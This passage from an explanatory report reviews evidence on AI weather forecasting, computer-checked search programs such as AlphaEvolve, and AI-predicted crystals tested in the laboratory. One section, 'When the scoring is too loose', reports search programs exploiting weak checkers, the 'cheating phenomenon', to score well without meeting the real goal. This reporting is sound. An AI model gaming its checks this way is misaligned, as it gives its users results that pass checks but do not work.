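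The main objection concerns the choice of cases. Anyone who grades forecasts only on days when a record fell will favour a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms don't count. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran a second test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, which the physics model also won. But Zhang was later a co-author of Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which found that the ranking depends strongly on the score. These are its figures for heat records in 2022, including Microsoft's model Aurora:

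| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECMWF physics model | 47% | 65% | 1.5 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.4 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.4 |

The physics model missed the fewest records, but about two-thirds of its record forecasts were wrong. On a score that counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than the learned models at longer lead times. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, though a city deciding whether to open cooling centres might want misses penalised more heavily. When Biegert and colleagues assessed how informative the forecasts were separately from how well calibrated they were, they found the models roughly equally informative about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI-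 and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings.

The choice of reference data can also change which model does best. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) re-examined forecasts for 2020. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than the physics model when the forecasts were checked against ERA5, but the physics model had the smallest errors when they were checked against its own analysis.

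All these comparisons used single forecasts, and a model trained on squared error will blur extremes whether or not it can extrapolate. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between ensembles, for 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, including one in London on 19 July in a forecast made three and a half days earlier. For WeatherNext 2, Google's successor to GenCast, the figure was 9 to 17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 40% more records than occurred. On a score that counts both misses and false alarms, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the uncorrected physics ensemble three days ahead, and the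 corrected ensemble was 14% better. The learned models also did better when checked against weather station readings, so the choice of reference data is less of a concern here.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested ensembles for 2022 and found that four learned models beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. Two days ahead, their scores for heat were 18 to 34% better. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage in that comparison came from cases where no record fell, because it gave fewer false alarms. It was no better when a record did fall. The other three models beat the physics ensemble in both kinds of case. For wind, three of the four models did better at the record threshold, but their advantage often disappeared for more extreme winds at longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse throughout.

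ECMWF's results in 2026 were also mixed. *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) examined the heat at London Heathrow on 26 May and at Angers in France on 24 June. AIFS's short-range forecasts for both were warmer than the physics forecasts and closer to the observed temperatures, and the AIFS ensemble gave a stronger signal five to eight days ahead. These are only two cases, and the physics model has long tended to make heatwaves too cool. Over Germany, AIFS was too warm. *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes* (Gascón) found that in mountainous areas AIFS predicted slightly more of the hottest days but gave many more false alarms. It also missed the cold air that collects in valleys at night. Its winter forecasts for one valley station were about 5°C too warm, compared with about 2°C for the physics model.

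Together, the ensemble results are good evidence that learned models can predict unprecedented heat, at least where it is only locally unprecedented. A temperature that breaks the record in London is normal in Madrid, so a model's global training data may include similar heat. It is still unclear whether learned models can predict extreme wind.

### Hurricanes

After each season, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a report on how far its forecast storm positions were from the actual positions, based on a reconstruction of each storm's path. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts were off by an average of 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. They beat every computer model except the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble, which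 was slightly better from 12 hours to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the Google model excelled from two to five days ahead.

2025 was also the first season in which NHC forecasters used learned models, so the official forecast was not an AI-free baseline. The physics models are a clearer comparison, and the main American one was among the least accurate for storm tracks.

There are no official figures for 2026 yet. Former NHC branch chief James Franklin calculated unofficial ones up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, which Local 10 reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). By his figures, the Google model's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones. In October, the model correctly forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle,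 while conventional models initially favoured Louisiana, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

Learned models have done less well at predicting storm strength. In Franklin's figures, the Google model only matched the official intensity forecasts, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. AIFS predicts tracks well, but the storms it forecasts are much too weak. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut this error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. So far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

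Emergency planners need consistent forecasts as well as accurate ones. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the Google model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around from one run to the next, while the NHC forecast shifted steadily east. NHC forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency, because officials can't reverse an evacuation decision every six hours.

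### What learned models still take from physics

Learned models have replaced one step of forecasting, the calculation that moves the weather forward in time, but they still depend on physics models for most of the rest. Their training data, ERA5, combines observations with a physics model. Each AIFS forecast also starts from an ECMWF analysis, which requires the observing network, data assimilation and a short forecast from the physics model. Researchers are starting to build models that forecast directly from observations, which could remove the need for assimilation but not for satellites and weather stations.

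AIFS also lacks some useful products. It gives results only every six hours, so it can't properly estimate the day's highest temperature, although an hourly version is in development. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics model indispensable for fine detail and for the links between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system. ECMWF is also developing a hybrid that steers the physics ensemble towards the large-scale weather patterns AIFS predicts. All of this needed decades of public spending on physics models and observations, but not a general-purpose model.

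### From better forecasts to benefits

The clearest saving is in computing. Kocsis and Baran report that AIFS produces forecasts ten times faster than the physics model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF still runs both, so it has not yet saved that energy. The gain may be larger for countries that can't afford a supercomputer, since they could run a learned model if someone else supplied the starting analysis.

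Better warnings could save lives, but the checks described above measure forecast errors in degrees and nautical miles, not deaths. Google DeepMind says in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its announcement of the cyclone model's public release, that the forecasts can give an extra day of warning. The value of that day depends on what people would otherwise have known and on whether they act. Before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, for example, Google's model was the most accurate, but the American weather agency NOAA described it in slides as only comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast, which had the storm's track wrong by just 11 nautical miles four days ahead. AI therefore added little to the track warning in this case, even though the model performed extremely well.

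Forecasts can benefit farmers more directly. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted predictions of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. The predictions drew on AIFS and on NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines learned parts with physics equations. A farmer who sows just before a long dry spell can lose the seed, so a few weeks' notice could be very valuable.

The economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues tested whether farmers use such forecasts by randomly assigning villages in the Indian state of Telangana to receive one for the monsoon. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on seed and other supplies. The forecast did not come from one of the new learned models, so the trial is evidence for the value of monsoon forecasts in general. To measure what AI adds to farmers' incomes,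 researchers would have to give some villages the AI forecast and others the best older one.

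## Search programs for mathematics and algorithms, checked by computer

In parts of mathematics and computer science, a computer can score a proposed answer within seconds, so a search program can try thousands or millions of answers and build on the best. Google DeepMind developed the four best-known programs of this kind: AlphaTensor (2022), AlphaDev and FunSearch (both 2023), and AlphaEvolve (2025).

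### The shared method

These programs work on problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Suppose a couple wants to seat 100 wedding guests at ten tables with as few feuding pairs as possible at the same table. Anyone can count the feuding pairs seated together in a finished plan, but there are too many plans to try them all. A search program starts with some plan, generates variations, scores them with an automatic checker, keeps the best, and then varies those.

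Researchers have used such searches for decades, including on computer code. The weak point was the variation step, because random changes usually break code and good rules for changing it are hard to write by hand. The four programs use a neural network for this step. In AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, the network has learned which moves are promising by playing a game repeatedly. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the network is a language model that rewrites code. Nonsensical suggestions do little harm because the checker rejects them.

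### Multiplying two matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to draw graphics or run neural networks. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the result. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

Suppose the first matrix has 2 and 3 in its top row, and the second has 5 and 4 in its right-hand column. The school method calculates the top right entry of the result as 2×5 + 3×4 = 22. Strassen's method calculates 2×(5−4) = 2 and (2+3)×4 = 20, which also add to 22. Both methods use two multiplications for this entry, but Strassen's reuses both products in other entries, so seven multiplications are enough for the whole result.

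For 4×4 matrices, the school method takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's method can treat each 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of blocks. It then needs seven multiplications of blocks, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, or 49 in total. The same trick works for larger matrices, and the savings compound. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a method that needed 48 multiplications instead of 49 at the 4×4 level would save about 12% of the multiplications. (Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work on blocks, so they are no help with larger matrices.)

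Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes the multiplication task. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Any game that reaches all zeros gives a correct method. Each turn usually has more than a trillion possible moves, so the network in their system, AlphaTensor, picks out a few worth exploring. It learned to do this from its own finished games and from made-up puzzles with known solutions.

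AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it found more than 14,000 different methods that use 49 multiplications, but none that use fewer. It did reduce the number for some other sizes, for example from 80 to 76 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix.

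In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Google DeepMind presented it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. The method also works for matrices of ordinary numbers, but it offers no saving there because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications.

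*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) soon removed this limitation with a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only ordinary fractions. The paper also notes that a similar result had already been announced. The follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), reports that the method announced earlier can't be freed of complex numbers.

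| Method for two 4×4 matrices | Number system | Multiplications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School method | Any | 64 |
| Strassen's method, applied twice | Any | 49 |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Modulo 2 only | 47 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Complex numbers | 48 |
| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | Any in which one can divide by 2 | 48 |

These are confirmed mathematical results, but their practical value is uncertain. The new method saves only 2% of the multiplications at each level, requires many additions, and can magnify rounding errors. The 2026 version reduces those errors but uses somewhat more operations.

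### Sorting short lists

AlphaDev plays a similar game, building a program one processor instruction at a time. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, used it to write routines that sort very short lists. The score depended on whether the routine sorted the test lists correctly and on how short or fast it was. Engineers had already heavily optimised such routines, because programs that sort long lists call them repeatedly.

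AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and one that sorts five numbers in 42 instead of 46. For four numbers it only matched the existing 28. One saving comes from a step where the standard routine finds the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so comparing A with B is enough.

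The new routines for three, four and five numbers are now in the LLVM C++ library, which has several million users. Mankowitz and colleagues also measured running times on 100 machines for routines that accept lists of varying length, and found AlphaDev's versions 4 to 6% faster.

### Cap sets

FunSearch, the first of the two programs based on language models, is best known for its work on the cap set problem. In two dimensions, the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a 3×3 grid without choosing three in a line, where a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back in on the other. The maximum is four points. The full problem extends this to grids with more dimensions, and mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

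In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used a system called FunSearch to look for large sets of points that contain no complete line. A fixed program adds points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model rewrites only the short function that sets the priorities. Each prompt contains two earlier functions, ordered by score, and the model writes the next in the series. After roughly a million attempts, FunSearch found a function that produces 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before.

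People can read such a function and learn from it. In a related search, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the best function treated certain groups of coordinates in the same way. They then searched specifically for solutions with this symmetry and got considerably better results than FunSearch had alone.

That related search concerns how fast the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. FunSearch's own solution raised the proven minimum for this growth factor from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric solutions raised it again. The researchers call the overall gain the largest in 20 years. But the proven maximum is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

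### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch is limited to one function of 10 to 20 lines. It also uses stronger language models and needs thousands of attempts, where FunSearch needs millions. The code AlphaEvolve rewrites is often a search program, and the checker gives each version a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials, each of which takes much less computation than the call.

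The broadest test, reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev et al., 2025), ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner work at Google DeepMind, and their co-authors, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, are university mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the remaining eight. Some of the answers it matched were already the best possible.

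The improvements are slight. In an earlier result of the same kind, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one. The previous record was 592.

The study is unusually informative because it includes every problem the four mathematicians tried, even those they attempted only briefly. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models in general are achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." However, most of the 67 problems ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, which is what AlphaEvolve was designed for, so they are not a fair sample of mathematics.

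Gómez-Serrano thinks that an expert in the relevant field could have obtained any one result in a few months. The four authors, who were not experts in many of these fields, needed a day or two per problem. If he is right, AlphaEvolve did the equivalent of a few months of expert work on each problem, which adds up across dozens of problems that experts may not have had time for. Georgiev and colleagues similarly conclude in their paper that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of existing mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas.

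The results also depended on what people told the program. On one problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only mediocre constructions. When the researchers told it that a better construction of a certain size was possible, it improved immediately and eventually reached that size. Users who were experts in a problem always got much better results than non-experts.

The search occasionally finds something nobody was looking for. In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to study the ways of ordering a list. Reading the resulting code, they noticed that it became very short for lists whose length is a power of two. This led them to very large high-dimensional cubes in a structure mathematicians had studied for decades.

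Other groups can reproduce at least part of AlphaEvolve's performance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

### When the scoring is too loose

A search program maximises whatever the checker measures, which may differ from what its users wanted. Suppose the users want a function that is positive everywhere. A checker can't test every point, so it might test a thousand. If negative values improve the score, the search will tend to produce functions that dip below zero between the tested points.

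Georgiev and colleagues ran into loopholes of this kind, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some came from checking a condition only at separate points when it must hold everywhere, as in the example, and others from relying on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. The remedy is a stricter checker. In the matrix search, for instance, Google DeepMind rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number before checking the result, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass.

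Designing a good score can take much longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Much of this time may go into learning how to pose problems, since Georgiev and colleagues report getting better at it with practice.

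### Practical gains

In engineering, Google has put many of AlphaEvolve's results to use.

| Application | Reported gain | Whose figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources | Google |
| Matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster on average, which cuts training time by 1% | Google |
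| Code for attention, a core step in language models | 32% faster | Google |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage | Google |
| Software that corrects DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | Google, with a supporting statement from the instrument maker PacBio |
| Warehouse routes at the company FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | Google and FM Logistic |

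All of these figures come from Google and its customers. The customers' statements appear in promotional material such as *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), where Google has no reason to mention customers who gained nothing. AlphaDev's sorting routines are easier to verify because the library's code is public.

The data-centre figure is probably the most reliable of Google's own figures. Google compared the new rule with the one it was already using. The new rule also did better on recent workloads not used in the search, and measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulation. Google DeepMind also published the rule, which is only a few lines long. The gain is only 0.7%, but it applies to all of Google's computing.

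AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the designers confirmed that the change was correct. Google DeepMind acknowledges that other design software, used later in the process, independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve caught it earlier but may have added nothing to the finished chip. In 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a counterintuitive circuit design from AlphaEvolve had gone into its next generation of chips, but did not say how much it saves.

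The DNA result is the closest to medicine. PacBio hopes more accurate data will help researchers find disease-causing mutations they would otherwise miss, but there is no evidence yet of a benefit to patients.

### Constructions, proofs and theories

The method works only on problems where a computer can score the proposed solutions. Google DeepMind says this rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. For example, no program can calculate whether a new drug will help patients.

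The score should also reward partial progress. One of the 67 problems involves arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for a near miss, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead, which worked better and faster.

Search programs produce examples more readily than proofs. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, so the largest such set has at least 512 points. Ruling out 513 would require an argument about every possible set, which a single example can't provide.

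Search programs can sometimes find the example that a proof needs. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve on the problem of dividing a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Theorists already knew how to turn certain small networks into proofs that even approximate solutions are hard to find. AlphaEvolve found a better small network, with 19 nodes. The resulting theorem shows that no efficient method can guarantee more than 98.7% of the best possible score, assuming, as most computer scientists believe, that the hardest problems of this type have no efficient solution. The previous limit was 98.83%. Because AlphaEvolve had also made the program that checks the networks 10,000 times faster, the researchers confirmed the final network with the original, slower version.

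In other cases, a different system wrote the proof. For one geometric construction AlphaEvolve found in three dimensions, Google's reasoning model Deep Think wrote a proof, and another program, AlphaProof, translated it into a form a computer could verify. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. General-purpose models have since resolved many open problems, including some that don't suit AlphaEvolve's method (*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, 2026).

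Evidence that such searches can produce scientific theories is thin. A laboratory at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that model how death rates rise with age, and the search arrived at a formula published in the 1990s. The laboratory says the program had no prior knowledge of that literature, but this is hard to confirm, because the formula may well have been in the training data of AlphaEvolve's language model.

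### The record without AlphaEvolve

Google's descriptions of AlphaEvolve don't settle whether it is a narrow tool. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls it a "specialized AI coding agent", while Google DeepMind wrote in 2026 that it was becoming a "versatile, general-purpose system". The developers' papers on AlphaTensor and AlphaDev also call them "agents", because reinforcement learning researchers use the word for any program that learns to choose moves, however narrow its task.

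It arguably counts as narrow because people still pose the problem and judge the result. A director at JetBrains, a software company and Google customer, says its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

The argument against counting AlphaEvolve as a narrow tool is that it depends on general-purpose language models, and tests show that the quality of those models matters. AlphaEvolve did worse at finding methods for multiplying matrices when Google DeepMind replaced its usual mixture of models with a single small one. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record on an easy problem for a few dollars with a cheap model, but on a harder problem that model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

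FunSearch depends less on general models. It used a general model that Google had trained further on code, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that exactly which model they used made little difference as long as it had been trained on enough code. A model that only writes code would probably have been good enough.

Without AlphaEvolve, the record still includes AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication methods, AlphaDev's sorting routines and probably FunSearch's cap sets, but not the 48-multiplication method, the results on the 67 problems or any of the gains in the table of practical applications. AlphaEvolve even outdid AlphaTensor, the specialist system, at matrix multiplication, improving the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes several years later.

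The remaining programs also require more work from people. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that earlier machine-learning methods had also led to unexpected discoveries, but that using them was a "real engineering effort" and extremely difficult for a mathematician without a background in machine learning. With language models, he can do an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier, although most of these experiments don't work. Without general-purpose models, computer-checked search would probably still produce discoveries, but more slowly and mainly on problems that a specialist team had chosen to build a program for.

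## Predicted materials tested in the laboratory

Programs that search for new crystals also have an automatic score, the calculated energy, which indicates whether a crystal should be stable. Unlike a checker for matrix multiplication, which can confirm that a method works, this score can't confirm that chemists can make the crystal. Three projects show what such calculations can achieve. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted hundreds of thousands of stable crystals. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, tried to make some predicted compounds. Microsoft's MatterGen generates designs for crystals with requested properties.

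### How a computer predicts a stable crystal

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three dimensions, and its smallest repeating block is called the unit cell. In principle, quantum mechanics gives the energy of any such pattern, but an exact calculation must track how every electron affects every other, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows. Density functional theory (DFT) instead uses the electron density, which is the amount of electron charge at each point in space, and an approximate formula for how electrons interact.

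Even a compound with a low energy can be unstable, because the same atoms might have a lower energy in some other combination. Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy 100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the separate elements. (Typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV.) A chemist proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could also form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, which would average 50 meV per atom below the separate elements. A₃B should therefore be stable if DFT puts it at 60 meV per atom below the separate elements, but at 40 meV below it should tend to break down into AB and A.

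The lowest energies across all compositions form a boundary called the convex hull. In the second case, A₃B is 10 meV per atom above the hull. A stable compound can also end up above the hull later, when somebody finds a competing material that lowers the boundary.

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues point out in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025) that many compounds on the hull are hard to make, while some above it occur in nature. Diamond is less stable than graphite under ordinary conditions, but it persists because strong bonds would have to break for its atoms to rearrange. Similarly, a stable compound may never form if its ingredients get stuck at an intermediate stage. DFT's approximations also cause errors, and the standard calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, whereas chemists make most of these compounds in furnaces.

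Heat matters especially for crystals that contain similar elements. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions in the unit cell, while in a disordered one, two elements share a set of positions at random. Because so many random arrangements are possible, disorder lowers the free energy, which determines which form is stable at a given temperature. If the two elements share the positions equally, the free energy falls by kT ln 2 per position, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant. This reduction is zero at absolute zero, so the calculation gives some ordered pattern as the most stable. At 1,000°C it is about 76 meV per position, which can easily exceed any energy saved by keeping two similar elements in separate positions.

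### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

GNoME is a neural network that estimates a crystal's energy much faster than DFT can calculate it. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues first trained it on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated structures. They then produced more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals. They used GNoME to pick the most promising candidates, calculated their energies with DFT, and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of GNoME's picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

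The search found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with everything in the earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another. Researchers previously knew of about 48,000 stable crystals by the same standard.

GNoME predicts DFT's results well, but DFT could be wrong about the crystals. To check, Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of the energies with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable. They also found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. These matches are good evidence that many of the predictions describe real compounds, but they don't show that GNoME helped anyone make them. They also come without a count of predicted crystals that chemists tried and failed to make.

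### Are the crystals new and useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), assessed whether GNoME's predictions were credible, new and useful. They read the first 250 entries in a public showcase of 2,047 GNoME compounds, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870.

All ten had a close relative in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of experimentally measured inorganic crystals. The relative usually had a more symmetrical structure, because GNoME's version put similar elements in separate positions. In one showcase entry, TbSmSeO₂, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, although the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. Cheetham and Seshadri expect them to mix at random in any real sample. The compound would then have the same structure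 as the known compound La₂SeO₂, with other rare-earth metals in place of lanthanum.

Other entries are impractical. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in tiny quantities. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list. One showcased compound, TbSmF₃₀, has so much fluorine that its structure includes loose fluorine molecules.

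A hand check of 260 entries can't show how common such problems are, particularly since 250 of them were the first in the list. But Cheetham and Seshadri also compared the symmetry of all 384,870 structures with that of known crystals in the ICSD. The two most common symmetry types in the ICSD account for about 16% of its structures but only about 2% of GNoME's. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute the gap mainly to artificial ordering.

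They also object to the word "materials", because in their field a material is a compound that does something useful, and nobody had demonstrated a use for any of these compounds. They found the overall compositions credible, though, and expect some of the rest to be new.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims (*Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*). It said scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that using known structures with different elements was partly by design. The second point reasonably answers the complaint about familiar structures, since swapping one element can greatly change a crystal's properties. It doesn't address disorder, because the predicted crystal may not exist if two of its elements mix at random.

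Jakob and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They took 118,684 measured crystals from the ICSD and used 60% of them to train a classifier that predicts from a chemical formula alone whether different elements will share positions. It classified 90% of the crystals left out of training correctly, compared with 65% if every crystal were assumed to be ordered. Applied to GNoME's crystals, it predicted disorder in 80 to 84%. The lower figure uses a stricter threshold, at which fewer than 5% of the ordered crystals in the test set were wrongly classified as disordered. For predicted crystals in the Materials Project, the range was 39 to 47%.

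The estimate for GNoME is less certain than the narrow range suggests, because the two figures differ only in the threshold. Jakob and colleagues also warn of significant uncertainty because GNoME's formulas are quite unlike those in the ICSD. A high rate of disorder still makes sense, since GNoME's crystals tend to contain many elements, which gives more chances for two of them to mix. The search also excluded compounds already in databases of ordered crystals, so those left were more likely to be disordered.

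Disordered compounds can still be useful. Battery researchers are studying some of them because disorder improves them, and calculations on the ordered version can still give a rough idea of a material's properties. But perhaps four-fifths of the structures on the list are wrongly shown as ordered, so it contains far fewer than 381,000 new compounds.

### The A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tries to confirm predictions by making the predicted compounds. It runs without supervision, but it counts as a narrow tool here because people choose the targets and the procedure is fixed.

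In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave the laboratory targets that calculations placed on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. For each target, one model suggests starting powders by analogy with published recipes, and another suggests a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. Software then estimates how much of the product is the target. If it is less than half, another program identifies the intermediate compounds that formed and searches for a recipe that avoids them.

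Some ingredients for the compound CaFe₂P₂O₉ first formed two intermediates. Turning these into the target releases only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The A-Lab found a route whose last step releases 77 meV per atom, which raised the yield by about 70%.

The researchers originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, doubts emerged within days, and the critics included the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London.

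In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the X-ray data. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, researchers calculate the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjust the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. Different structures can give almost the same pattern, so a good match doesn't prove that the proposed structure is right. Leeman and colleagues therefore asked whether known compounds could explain the peaks equally well.

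Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes, and some compounds had several. For 24, there was no evidence that the elements were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known. For 18, the calculated pattern fitted the data very poorly. For eight, the A-Lab's researchers had fitted a different structure from the predicted one. Three compounds were already in the ICSD. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

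If the magnesium and nickel in Mg₃NiO₄, for example, were ordered as predicted, the diffraction pattern would have an extra peak at about 21°, but the data have no such peak. The measured unit cell is 4.203 Å wide, which is between the widths for magnesium oxide (4.214 Å) and nickel oxide (4.172 Å). It almost exactly matches the width expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel, a kind of material chemists have studied for decades.

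Other cases are less conclusive. Five of the targets contain lead and antimony and are related to the pigment Naples yellow. In three of the five, the elements that might be ordered scatter X-rays so similarly that the measurement could hardly detect ordering. Leeman and colleagues prefer the known disordered compounds as the simpler explanation. They had to recover the data from published plots and don't claim that their fits are definitive.

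*Nature* corrected the paper on 19 January 2026. The *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) says that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Helix, a science magazine from Northwestern University, had called this defence "a semantic retort". The paper's title now says "inorganic" instead of "novel". After refitting the X-ray data by hand, the researchers confirmed 36 of 40 successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

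In its correction, the A-Lab team concedes the point about novelty but maintains that the lab made most of its targets. The two sides are closer than they seem, because the team counts a target as made if a partly disordered version forms. They still disagree about how well the data identify some compounds, although outside reviewers have now checked the new analysis.

The A-Lab still produced a useful result about automation. It tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced the target. Of the 36 targets it made, 30 came from recipes based on published work. For the other six, the first recipes had produced none of the target, and a program that learns from failures found recipes that worked.

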